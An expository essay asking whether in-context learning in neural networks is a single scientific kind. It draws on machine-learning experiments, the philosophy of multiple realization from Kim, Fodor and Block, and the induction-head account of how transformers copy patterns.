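# In-context learning as a single kind across mechanisms and architectures

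## What in-context learning is and which systems do it

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to pick up a task from examples in its input. A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these weights a little at a time until the outputs are good enough. In-context learning happens after training. The network reads a few examples of a task and handles the next case better because of them, without changing its weights. The ability became famous through large language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Researchers have since reported it in networks of very different design and in simulated chemistry.

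*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates in-context learning with a short prompt (the text that a user puts in): "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →". A language model continues with "dog". The prompt doesn't mention French, English or translation, and only the two finished pairs show what the task is. But the model was trained on a great deal of French and English, so perhaps the pairs only determine which of its existing skills it uses.

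In-context learning is easier to see in a prompt made of numbers, such as the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) followed by the query 3. The first number in each pair is an input, the second is its output, and the query is an input whose output the network has to predict. Most people would see the rule as doubling and answer 6, but raising 2 to the power of the input also fits both pairs and gives 8. A network that answers 6 must have a bias toward doubling, which comes from training. If every rule it was trained on had the form y = wx, for some fixed number w, then the first pair is enough to determine that w is 2, so the answer must be 6.

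In-weights learning, by contrast, stores information in the weights during training. A network trained only on doubling would answer 6 when given 3 without any example pairs. Changing the pairs to (1, 3) and (2, 6) tells the two kinds of learning apart. An in-context learner should now answer 9, while the network that memorized doubling will still answer 6.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built this kind of test from handwritten characters. To test in-context learning, they showed a network four examples each of two characters that had never appeared in training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for each sequence. They then asked for the label of another drawing of one of the two characters, which the network could learn only from the examples. To test in-weights learning, they used characters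 from training with their usual labels and left the tested character out of the examples, so that only stored information could help. In most of their experiments, changes to the training data that improved one score lowered the other. A network could have both abilities when a few characters were very common in its training data and a great many were rare, roughly as words are in a language.

A network can also lose the ability to learn in context after acquiring it. Some of the networks that Chan and colleagues trained relied on the context at first, then relied more on their weights as training went on. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports that real language models, too, can lose in-context learning on material that further training makes them memorize. So "in-context learner" describes a particular trained network at a particular time, rather than a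 network design.

### From GPT-3 to a controlled test

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term "in-context learning" and introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. The paper describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, training on a huge body of text gives the model a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which the paper calls "in-context learning", the model uses those skills to adapt to the sequence it is given. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with as many examples as its input could hold (typically 10 to 100), with one example, and with only an instruction in plain English. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its accuracy was 64.3% with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many.

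Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from those examples or recognized tasks it had already learned in training. They suspected that the answer varies by task, since translation must be learned in training, whereas unscrambling words or using an invented word may be learned from the examples. This is hard to confirm for a model trained on much of the internet.

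Garg and colleagues got around the difficulty by training small networks from scratch on numerical prompts and nothing else. The networks were transformers, the design behind GPT-3, which keeps all earlier inputs available and compares them through an operation called attention. For each training prompt the researchers drew a function f at random from some class, drew random inputs, computed the outputs, and trained the network to predict each output from the pairs before it. Their definition of success is exact. A model M in-context learns a class of functions, up to an error ε, if

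$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ell\left(M(P),\, f(x_{\text{query}})\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here P is a prompt with its pairs and query, M(P) is the model's answer, ℓ measures how far that answer is from the true one (for instance, the squared difference), and 𝔼 is the average over randomly drawn prompts. The model can miss occasionally, as long as it does well on most functions in the class.

The main case was linear functions of 20 numbers. Each function multiplies the 20 inputs by 20 hidden coefficients and adds the results. The prompt (1, 2), (2, 4), 3 is the same problem with one input and one coefficient. Determining the 20 coefficients takes 20 pairs, after which least squares, the textbook method for such problems, makes no error. On a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40.

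Memory cannot account for this. The transformer was trained on about 32 million sets of coefficients, and Garg and colleagues calculated that using the best match among them would still leave an error of around 0.2. When they cut the number of distinct sets to 10,000, the best match's error rose to about 0.5, but the transformer did about as well as before. It also did reasonably well on prompts unlike those in training, such as ones with noise added to the outputs. These small networks therefore work out functions that were not in their training data, which answers, for them, the question that GPT-3 left open.

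To get that clarity, Garg and colleagues trained their networks on the same prompt format they tested them on, which nobody did with GPT-3. Some researchers think this makes it a different phenomenon from GPT-3's in-context learning. Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, study only networks that develop the ability without being trained specifically for it. They argue that a network trained on one family of prompts tends to fail on others, though they acknowledge that recent work in robotics casts doubt on this. Garg and colleagues' definition, by contrast, applies regardless of how a model acquired the ability. Whether findings about their small transformers hold for GPT-3 depends on how far one can generalize across in-context learners.

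### The narrow sense and the broad one

In-context learning, in the narrow sense, means inferring a new input-output rule from example pairs and applying it to a new input. More broadly, it means adapting to any kind of context. The term was loose from the start, since Brown and colleagues counted adapting to a plain instruction as in-context learning.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, defend the broad sense. They hold that a network does some in-context learning whenever earlier material in a sequence non-trivially improves its later predictions. This includes following an instruction, playing a role, and working out that "it" means the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Work in this tradition usually measures in-context learning by whether a language model's prediction error is lower late in a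 text than early on. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), for example, uses this as its definition.

The broad sense of the term covers a great deal. Suppose a network trains on records of coin flips, where each record comes from one of many differently biased coins. After a few flips, a good predictor can partly infer which coin produced the record, so it predicts the remaining flips better. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) argues that a network that has learned to predict such mixed data well must adapt to context. Lampinen and colleagues accept that even very crude language models, which look only at the last few words, adapt a little, and that their definition may seem to make the term meaningless. They reply that the simple and impressive forms may share mechanisms or interfere with each other, and that a narrow definition would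 hide this. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, go further and count training itself as in-context learning, with all the training data as the context, which removes the contrast with in-weights learning.

Breslow and colleagues use the narrow sense and have a good test for it. They gave networks example pairs from 100 tasks, most of which turn one string of eight binary digits into another, for example by reversing it, and then gave the same examples with the outputs shuffled among the inputs. (Shuffling the outputs of the numerical prompt would give (1, 4) and (2, 2).) A network that has inferred the rule should do better with the true pairs, while one that relies only on what outputs tend to look like should do equally well with both. With 64 examples, the language model Qwen3-14B got 30.0% right with the true pairs and 16.1% with the shuffled ones.

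In their test of a network trained on chess games, which used shorter strings, accuracy rose as the examples accumulated, but it rose just as much when the examples were shuffled. The network is an in-context learner in the broad sense because it adapts to its context, but by this test it is not one in the narrow sense. Breslow and colleagues treat the failure as weak evidence, since the network might have succeeded with a different encoding of the task. Still, the case shows that the choice of definition changes which systems count as in-context learners, and therefore which generalizations could hold for all of them. Few generalizations are likely to hold for everything that uses context, so the narrow sense is more likely to support them, if either does.

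### Two ways of carrying the past

Attention is how a transformer brings earlier parts of its input to bear on the current one. For each item the network computes three lists of numbers, or vectors: a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. (This "query" is a different thing from the query at the end of a prompt.) An attention head, the unit that does the work, compares the q of the current item with the k of each item so far. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 and mixes the values in those shares:

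$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j}}$$

The product q · kᵢ is large when the two vectors point the same way, so items that match the current one get the largest shares. (Transformers also divide the scores by a constant.) Training fixes how the network computes the three vectors, but the shares depend on the input. Suppose a head compares the 3 in the numerical prompt with the 1 and the 2, and the values are the outputs, 2 and 4. The weighted average then lies between 2 and 4, so it cannot be 6. A transformer that answers 6 must be doing something more elaborate with its attention, and researchers have proposed several accounts of how it does so.

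A recurrent network works without looking back. It reads one item at a time and keeps only a summary of what it has read, called its state: a vector h whose length stays the same however long the input grows. In the simplest version, each new item u updates the state like this:

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,u_t$$

A determines how much of the old summary is kept, and B determines what the new item adds. State-space models are recurrent networks of roughly this form. In Mamba, a well-known example, the update rule also depends on the item. For the numerical prompt, a state holding two running totals would be enough: the sum of each input times its output, 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, and the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 4 = 5. Dividing the first by the second gives 2, and 2 × 3 is 6. The network can discard each pair once the totals include it. A transformer keeps every pair, and the computation it needs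 grows steeply as the input gets longer. A recurrent network avoids that steep growth, but it has to compress the pairs before the query arrives.

### The systems

Networks without attention can learn in context, though attention looked essential for a while. Chan and colleagues found that the character data that turned transformers into in-context learners did not do the same for recurrent networks of the same size. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, then tested thirteen designs on a wider set of artificial tasks. The thirteen included recurrent networks, state-space models, transformers and convolutional networks (which slide a small filter along the input), and all of them learned in context, at least on the easier versions of the tasks. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) reports the ability in Mamba on both simple functions and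 language tasks. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found it in plain feedforward networks, which have no attention or running state and take in the whole prompt at once.

*In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention* (Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues, 2026) simulates mixtures of reacting chemicals. The prompt sets the speeds of the reactions, and the concentrations at which the mixture settles give the answer. The task is to find which example resembles the query and return its label, including for types of item absent from training. This doesn't require working out a function. If the examples showed numbers being doubled, such a system could return 4 for a 2 that was among them, but the experiment doesn't show that it could return 6 for a 3 that wasn't. It meets the narrow definition of in-context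 learning only if matching counts as a rule.

In-context learning also appears in models trained on many kinds of data. Breslow, Mishra and Revsine (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, found it in Evo2, a model trained mostly to predict the next letter of DNA. The later comparison that included the chess network also found it in models of proteins, images, whole-number sequences and time series, but only barely in a model of music. In robotics, NVIDIA reports that Skild AI's S1 model carries out a task after seeing it on video, with no change to the model's weights.

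All these systems fit one description, at least loosely, but they may not work in the same way. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, warn that a system's inputs and outputs are insufficient evidence of its mechanism. Even a single design can have more than one mechanism. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found different circuits in the same small transformer depending on how varied its training data were and how long it had trained. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that a function is not a scientific kind if different mechanisms perform it in different ways. If Kim is right, "in-context learner" may be little more than a convenient label.

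A practical question is whether researchers who discover something about one in-context learner may expect it of another. Suppose a researcher finds that a transformer stops learning in context when a certain type of attention head is disabled. That finding cannot apply to a chemical mixture, which has no attention heads. Suppose the researcher also finds that training the transformer on a wider variety of tasks improves its in-context learning. The same could be true of the mixture, but the finding in the transformer may or may not be a reason to think so.

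## Kim's argument that a function realized in many ways is not a kind

Philosophers were debating whether findings carry over from one mechanism to another long before in-context learning was studied. Their usual example was pain. In 1967 Hilary Putnam pointed out that if pain were one physical state of the brain, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in that state whenever they were in pain. He thought this very unlikely. Most philosophers of mind came to agree that pain is multiply realizable. On this view, a state is pain because of its function, meaning what causes it and what it causes, and different physical states (its realizers) can perform that function in different creatures. They concluded that psychology is a science in its own right, which brain science could never replace.

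Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, grants that pain has many realizers but argues that if they are really unlike each other, pain is not a kind and there is no general science of it. The argument isn't specific to pain, so it also threatens the claim that in-context learning is a single kind.

### The argument from jade

Kim starts with jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They have different molecular structures but look and feel much alike. His argument goes roughly like this:

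1. People have examined millions of pieces of jade, and (in Kim's example) every piece was green. "Jade is green" looks like a well-supported law.
2. Now suppose someone rechecks the records and discovers that all those pieces were jadeite and none were nephrite. The records still support "jadeite is green", but they have no bearing on "nephrite is green".
3. So "jade" is not projectible. Green samples give no reason to expect the next piece of jade to be green, unless it happens to be the same mineral. The trouble is that "jade" amounts to "jadeite or nephrite", a disjunction (an either-or category) of unlike things.
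4. A functional property is a disjunction as well. To be in pain is to have some state or other that performs the function of pain. If one state does this in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, then being in pain just is having the first, the second or the third.
5. Using a single word for the three states doesn't make them more alike. "Sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety" may be well confirmed in humans, but it is true of humans because of how their brains are wired. Martians have different wiring, so the human evidence gives no reason to expect anxious Martians.
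6. Laws have to be projectible, and a scientific kind has to figure in laws. Pain is therefore not a scientific kind.

One could resist the third step by insisting that green jadeite does confirm "all jade is green". Kim replies that this would make evidence much too cheap. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, explains why with a medical example. Suppose 50,000 people with arthritis have taken ibuprofen and it helped them all. Each of these people also belongs to the category "has arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the records would support the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone in it. But with A for arthritis, L for lupus and H for being helped,

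$$(A \lor L) \Rightarrow H \quad \text{entails} \quad L \Rightarrow H$$

so the records would also support the claim that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, about whom they contain no information.

Any category can be written as a disjunction, so that alone doesn't stop a category from being a kind. Every emerald is either an African emerald or a non-African emerald, and "emeralds are green" is still a good law. Kim answers that emeralds from different continents are alike in their causal powers and the two kinds of jade are not. For him, two things belong to one scientific kind to the extent that they can bring about similar effects. He adds that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it, since otherwise new powers would appear from nowhere. This premise is easy to accept for a trained network, whose output depends only on its input, its weights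 and the arithmetic that combines them. But Kim doesn't say how different two realizers have to be before findings about one stop applying to the other, and much of the later debate is about this.

### Separate theories for separate structures

Kim proposes replacing the general theory of pain with a separate theory for each type of structure, such as one for human pain and another for reptile pain. Anyone who wants a theory of all pain can join these together, but Kim warns them to "be careful, above all, with your inductions". He does not deny that jade and pain exist, and "table" is a useful word even though there are no laws of tables. On his view, human psychology is possible only because humans happen to be physically similar enough to share their realizers.

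For in-context learning, this seems to mean that transformers, state-space models and chemical mixtures each need their own theory. But Kim also says that a single system may have alternative mechanisms for the same function, and that an individual's mechanism may change over time. He deals with this by letting an individual belong to different structure types at different times. Small transformers seem to be an actual example of such variation, since Gibson and colleagues found different circuits in the same design, depending on its training. By Kim's reasoning, "transformer" may then be no better a category than "in-context learner", and the separate theories would have to be about mechanisms, wherever they occur. One theory could cover a transformer and a state-space model that used the same method, but might not cover two transformers that used different methods.

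It is unclear where to stop dividing a kind by its realizers. Block points out that if human pain also has several realizers, Kim has to narrow the kind to one person's pain, or to one person's pain right now. The problem is especially clear in neural networks, because two training runs that start from different random weights almost never end with the same weights. If every difference in the weights mattered, a finding about one network would give no reason to expect anything about another, even one with the same design and training data.

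### Money and the laws of economics

The view that Kim attacks owes much to Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974). Fodor's example is Gresham's law in economics, the principle that bad money drives out good. In *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, Loewer (2009) gives the example of Germans who hoarded gold in the 1920s, when large quantities of paper money came into circulation. Money can also be strings of shell beads, or a signature on a check. A physical description covering every payment would be an enormous list of alternatives with nothing interesting in common. Fodor thinks this doesn't affect whether Gresham's law is true or how well the evidence supports it.

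His picture of how such a law works is quite precise. Suppose the law is that situations of type S₁ bring about situations of type S₂. Each physical realizer P of the first leads, by its own physical law, to some realizer P* of the second:

$$P_1 \to P_1^*, \quad P_2 \to P_2^*, \quad \dots, \quad P_n \to P_n^*$$

S₁ may occasionally have a realizer that leads to no realizer of S₂. The higher-level law then has an exception, which the lower-level science can explain. For Fodor, this is why laws outside basic physics usually have exceptions. He denies that joining the lower-level laws that link these realizers makes a single physical law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates and that friction produces heat, but nobody would call it a law that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat.

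Kim objects that if pain and the long list of its realizers necessarily occur together, Fodor has to explain why pain is fit for laws when the list is not, and that the example of plants and friction only illustrates the problem. This seems right, but Gresham's law is awkward for Kim. Someone who has seen it work with coins has some reason to expect it with banknotes, because people who can pay with either sort of money will tend to spend the worse and keep the better. Kim could answer that this explanation depends on people, who are much the same in both cases, and that the material of the money was never the realizer that mattered. Either way, the expectation is reasonable because one explanation covers both cases.

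Fodor returned to the subject in a second paper, *Special Sciences* (1997). According to Block, its main new argument is that jade and pain are different sorts of disjunction. Jade is closed because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, while pain is open because a silicon creature could be in pain even if no such creature has ever existed. Block replies that pain's openness makes matters worse for Fodor. If a list of two unlike minerals is a poor basis for prediction, an endless list is presumably a poorer one. In-context learning is also open, since nothing in its definition limits which systems might do it.

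Fodor also admitted he was puzzled that there are any regularities above the level of physics, given how messy the physical details are. "I don't even know how to think about why", he wrote, as quoted by Loewer. On Loewer's reading, Fodor takes the higher-level laws to be facts over and above the physical ones, which Loewer finds immensely implausible. Loewer describes a more modest view, on which the laws of physics settle everything but a scientist can have good evidence for a higher-level law without knowing how physics makes it true. Biologists were in this position with Mendel's laws of inheritance. A researcher could likewise have good evidence for a regularity among in-context learners before anyone understands their mechanisms, though if the regularity is real, something about those mechanisms makes it hold.

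### Why unlike things might behave alike

Block agrees with Kim about some functions. One of his examples is dormitivity, the power to cause sleep. Secobarbital and diazepam both cause sleep, but they are chemically different and work in different ways. If a laboratory tested many samples of sleeping drugs and found that all of them caused cancer, but every sample was secobarbital, the result would be a poor reason to expect diazepam to cause cancer. "In-context learner" could be a similar term that names an effect without specifying its causes.

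Most functions that scientists study are harder to perform, though, and Block thinks this limits how differently they can be realized. In Walt Disney's films teacups think and talk, but in reality anything that thinks needs more structure than a teacup. Block uses the name "Disney Principle" for the idea that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. The tighter the limits, the more the realizers will resemble each other. Block guesses, for instance, that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think. The simulated chemical mixtures of Floyd and colleagues don't refute this, because matching a query to an example falls far short of thinking. But they suggest that simple in-context learning needs fairly little structure, so the Disney Principle may not constrain it much.

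Block also expects similarity because certain processes push different systems toward the same result. He mentions natural selection, learning and deliberate design, and training is an obvious candidate in neural networks. For example, eyes evolved more than once, children come to understand fractions in much the same way from different lessons, and designers make sure that pens don't dissolve in ink, however differently the pens work. These processes alone produce fairly shallow similarities, so we don't expect to find deep laws about pens. Block expects deeper similarities where a function is difficult and there are only a few ways to achieve it.

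He therefore divides the properties of a functional category in two. Some are there because of selection, learning or design, working within the limits of what is possible. His best example comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied how people and animals generalize from one thing to another. Someone who has enjoyed an unfamiliar fruit will probably try another that looks similar. Shepard found that the probability of generalizing falls off roughly exponentially with distance d in an abstract space of similarity,

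$$g(d) \approx e^{-kd}$$

where k sets how fast it falls. The curve fits pigeons seeing colors and people hearing Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build this curve into a creature, given a few simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings. Block would expect the next evolved creature to show it too, whatever its brain is like.

Other properties are incidental features of a particular realizer. In the Second World War, pilots in unpressurized planes felt pain in their teeth when their sinuses expanded. The pain turned out to be a replay of pain from old dental work done without a local anesthetic. We have little reason to expect this in a creature whose nerves are built differently.

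Block concludes that being a kind is relative and comes in degrees. Perceivers may form a good kind for predicting how they generalize but a poor one for predicting odd toothaches. Even a million pieces of green jadeite give slight reason to expect green nephrite, since both minerals pass for jade and so must look somewhat alike. If he is right, one should ask which properties carry over from one in-context learner to another, and how reliably, rather than simply whether in-context learners are a kind.

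Block makes this argument cautiously, because stories about what selection would favor are easy to invent. For example, pain's power to distract can seem useful because it makes a creature attend to its injury, but it would hinder someone running from a bear with a sprained ankle. He also says that nobody knows how strong the limits behind the Disney Principle are, or therefore how far Kim is wrong.

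### How selection can drive realizers apart

Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, argues that realizers differ mainly because of natural selection. Selection favors variants for their effects, so it cannot distinguish between two structures with the same effect. Mutation keeps supplying new structures, and any that works well enough can spread. Competition speeds this up, because one lineage's solution becomes part of its rivals' environment and creates a new problem for them. Rosenberg argues that, given enough time, some organism will evolve a causally new way to perform almost any function.

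Rosenberg uses genes as an example. "All genes are made of DNA" seemed true until biologists found viruses whose genes are made of RNA. RNA is chemically similar to DNA, so one could still say that all genes are nucleic acids. But biologists then found that prions, the proteins behind mad cow disease, pass on their shape without any nucleic acid. Rosenberg expects every generalization that links a function to its realizers to turn out to have exceptions like these. He expects the realizers of cognition to vary even more, because cognition is far more complicated than inheritance.

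This conflicts with Block less than it first seems to, because Block also expects selection to produce more variety in how things work than in what they do. Rosenberg's examples concern what genes are made of or what parts an eye has, while Shepard's curve concerns behavior, and a failure of the first sort of generalization doesn't show that the second sort fails. Rosenberg even quotes a good candidate for the second sort from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently because of how chromosomes pair up, swap segments and separate, and anything that paired and separated in the same way would give the same result, whatever it was made of. Rosenberg objects that explanations of this kind don't rest on laws as philosophers usually understand them, so their defenders must say how they explain anything. That is a fair demand on philosophers of explanation,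 but it gives biologists no reason to stop expecting independent inheritance in the next species.

Kim's argument is a reason for caution about neural networks. Training favors whatever mechanism gives good results, so similar performance is weak evidence of a similar mechanism.

### Kinds as parts of good models

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro posed a dilemma close to Kim's argument. If two things perform the same function through different causal properties, they belong to different kinds, so they are not two realizers of a single kind. If they perform it through the same properties, they are not really different realizers. Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, replies that different mechanisms can still have important effects in common, and gives a detailed example from vision.

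In many eyes, a strongly lit receptor dampens the signals of its neighbors, which makes edges look sharper. This is called lateral inhibition. It also creates illusory stripes, called Mach bands, where a gradual change in brightness levels off. A receptor at the bright end of the change has dimmer neighbors on one side, which dampen it less, so its signal is stronger than it should be and a bright stripe appears. A dark stripe appears at the other end. Horseshoe crabs and mammals both see Mach bands, but their wiring is very different. The crab's nerve fibers form what looks like a random tangle and use histamine as their chemical signal, while the mammal's retina has neat layers, many more types of cell and a different chemical. Engineers have also built lateral inhibition into silicon chips, which have no chemical signals.

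If the standard explanation is right, someone who learns that an animal has lateral inhibition has reason to expect Mach bands in it, even without knowing anything about its cells. Weiskopf acknowledges that the explanation is disputed, partly because the bands don't seem to appear where brightness changes abruptly. Still, the example illustrates a good reply to Kim, because the crab and the mammal differ in their details but share a causal pattern that explains the effect.

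Weiskopf goes on to propose a different idea of kinds, based on their role in successful models. Many animals have circuits called central pattern generators, which produce the rhythms for walking, swimming or digesting. In one simulation of a three-neuron circuit from the lobster, more than 450,000 versions with different connections produced the right rhythm. Weiskopf counts these circuits as a kind because they keep turning up in successful models of what animals can do, though he accepts that there may be few laws about them. He says the same of short-term memory stores, a useful category in psychology and computing even if little else is true of all of them.

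"In-context learner" could easily be a kind in this sense. The category might help to explain how a language model copes with an invented word, or how a robot copies a task from a video, even if no finding about transformers carried over to state-space models. Weiskopf's proposal therefore justifies using the term but leaves open whether researchers may project findings from one in-context learner to another.

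### When two realizers count as different

Kim's argument has force only where the realizers really differ, and it is easy to exaggerate differences. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), set four conditions. Two things are different realizers of a function if:

- one scientific classification puts them together;
- another classification separates them;
- the features that separate them are among those that make them count as performing the function;
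- the difference goes beyond ordinary variation among things that perform it.

They illustrate this with corkscrews. Two waiter's corkscrews of different colors are not different realizers, because color doesn't affect how they pull corks. Two with slightly different handle lengths aren't either, because although length affects how they work, a small difference in it is ordinary variation. A waiter's corkscrew and a double-lever one do count as different realizers, according to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

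Many famous examples fail these conditions. In one experiment, researchers rewired the brains of ferrets to send signals from the eyes to the part that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, though less well than usual. Thomas Polger argues that this isn't a new realizer of sight, because the rewired region came to work just as the normal visual region does. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the evidence for multiple realization of minds is much weaker than philosophers usually suppose. Weiskopf thinks the eyes of crabs and mammals still meet the conditions, because they differ in many ways beyond small variations in lateral inhibition.

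These conditions help sort neural networks. Running the same transformer on two brands of chip is like changing the color of the corkscrew, and training it twice from different random weights will often be like changing the length of the handle. A network that stores every example pair and compares the query with each one seems to differ in the relevant way from one that keeps only running totals, because the two use the examples differently.

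But a difference in architecture doesn't guarantee a difference in realizer. A transformer can access all the earlier pairs, but it might use them to compute the same running totals that a recurrent network would keep. The two networks might then count as the same realizer. To find out, someone has to examine what each network computes. If most in-context learners turned out to share one method, Kim's objection would no longer apply, and findings about that method would carry over from one learner to another without Block's forces of convergence.

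### What deep learning adds

Putnam and Fodor had to rely largely on imagined machines. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that deep neural networks are the most plausible examples so far of something other than a brain having human mental capacities, such as recognizing speech and objects and processing language. They don't claim to have shown that any particular network shares a capacity with people, which they say would take much more detailed work.

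McGrath and Russin's main point is that studying the details of one realizer can help us understand a function even when those details are inessential to it. Philosophers have often assumed that it can't. Their example is chess. A pawn can be a piece of plastic, a coconut or an icon on a screen, and someone who knows the rules learns nothing about them from its shape. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game could notice that all the pieces in the front row look the same, and guess that they move in the same way. The guess would be right for every chess set, including sets where the front-row pieces look different from one another. Studying a transformer's internals could similarly suggest a hypothesis about in-context learners that have no attention heads, though the hypothesis would still need testing on those systems.

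McGrath and Russin also object to broadening terms so that realizers look more alike than they are. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale had argued that different species share the same brain areas, because neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what they do. McGrath and Russin reply that extending "brain area" to artificial networks would make it a purely functional term, so the same area would have many realizers and the original problem would return. Researchers would make the same mistake if they called anything that looks up earlier items an "attention head". Far more in-context learners would then have attention heads, but nobody would have learned anything new about how those learners work.

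### A test for in-context learners

Kim's argument doesn't prove that in-context learners fail to be a kind. It assumes that their mechanisms differ in ways that matter, and that nothing makes the different mechanisms behave alike. But it does show what someone who thinks they are a kind would have to find. A generalization about in-context learners counts in favor of a kind only if it meets three conditions:

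1. It does not follow from the definition of in-context learning.
2. It holds across different realizers.
3. There is an explanation of why it holds across them.

Some generalizations are true of every in-context learner for uninteresting reasons. "In-context learners do better after seeing examples" is true by definition, like "sleeping drugs cause sleep". In the narrow sense of the term, "they do worse when someone shuffles the outputs" is hardly more informative, because a network must pass that test to count as an in-context learner. Other generalizations follow from the task. No system can determine 20 unrelated coefficients from ten example pairs, but this is a fact of algebra that applies equally to a person working by hand. However, a trained transformer also comes close to the best possible answer once it has enough pairs, and this is a real finding because the definition doesn't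 require it to do so well.

The second condition guards against the mistake in the jade example. A regularity might hold in a hundred transformers of different sizes that all use the same mechanism, but that sample would be like a hundred pieces of jadeite. Adding a state-space model to the sample helps only if it uses a different mechanism. A regularity can have some exceptions, as Fodor's laws do, and still pass if the mechanisms involved explain them.

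An explanation is necessary because two mechanisms could agree by coincidence, which would give no reason to expect a third to agree. The explanation also determines which systems the generalization covers. For example, transformers and state-space models might both tend to make the same mistake when they have only a few examples. If this is because they were trained on the same text, the finding is about networks trained on that text, and we have no reason to expect the mistake in a chemical mixture. If it is because any system with little evidence has to rely on what was common in its training, the mixture should make a similar mistake. In the first case, "in-context learner" would be the wrong category for the finding, even though every system in the sample was one.

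The idea that training on more varied tasks improves in-context learning meets the first condition, because the definition doesn't mention how varied the training was. Whether it meets the other two depends on what the mechanisms are and why variety helps.

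## Induction heads: matching earlier items and copying what followed

According to the best-known account, transformers learn in context by copying. When an item comes up again, a pair of attention heads finds what followed it before and predicts the same thing. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested that this circuit is responsible for most in-context learning, even in large language models. If they are right, transformers of very different sizes share a realizer, so Kim's objection has little force when applied to them.

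### The two-layer circuit

A transformer represents each item as a vector, and the attention heads in each layer add information to it that later layers can use. Copying what followed an item normally takes two layers, because a head in the first layer can find earlier copies of the current item but can't pick out the items that came after them.

Suppose the input is A B A C A B A and the network has to predict the next letter. The circuit works in two steps:

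1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and writes the letter there into the current position's vector. Each vector now holds a letter and its predecessor.
2. A head in the second layer, the induction head, computes its query from the current letter and its keys from the stored predecessors. It attends to the positions where the two match and copies the letters it finds there.

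| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Stored predecessor | none | A | B | A | C | A | B |

The current letter is the A at position 7. The stored predecessor is A at positions 2, 4 and 6, which hold B, C and B. If a match gets a score of c and everything else gets 0, each matching position's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{c}}{3e^{c} + 4}$$

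which approaches 1/3 as c grows (at c = 5 it is already 0.330). The head therefore predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, which is how often each has followed A so far.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, call a head that reproduces these frequencies a statistical induction head. They prove that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can compute the frequencies. They also trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which each item's probability depends only on the item before it. Every sequence came from a new chain with randomly drawn probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the sequence. The trained networks predicted almost as well as possible, and their attention followed the two steps above.

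The best possible prediction differs slightly from the plain frequencies. If all sets of probabilities were equally likely in training, it is

$$P(\text{next} = j) = \frac{c_j + 1}{N + k}$$

where c_j is the number of times j has followed the current item, N is the number of times anything has, and k is the number of possible items. With three possible letters, this gives B a probability of 1/2, C 1/3 and A 1/6. The plain frequencies give A no chance at all, which is too confident after only three observations. In a long sequence the two estimates nearly agree.

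"Induction head" is itself a functional term, and more than one circuit can realize it. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a random sequence that repeats. It has to attend to whatever followed the current item last time and make the network more likely to predict it. In GPT-2, they saw evidence of a different circuit, in which the earlier head finds previous copies of the current word and passes on their positions, and the later head attends one place further along.

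### How the circuit forms

Edelman and colleagues' networks learned in stages. At first they gave every letter the same probability. Then they went by how common each letter was in the sequence. In the example, this would favor A, which makes up four of the seven letters, even though A has never followed A. After a long plateau, the networks abruptly switched to using the frequencies of pairs. They learned the pair frequencies much faster when the researchers changed the training data so that overall letter frequencies didn't help, which suggests that the simpler solution had delayed the better one.

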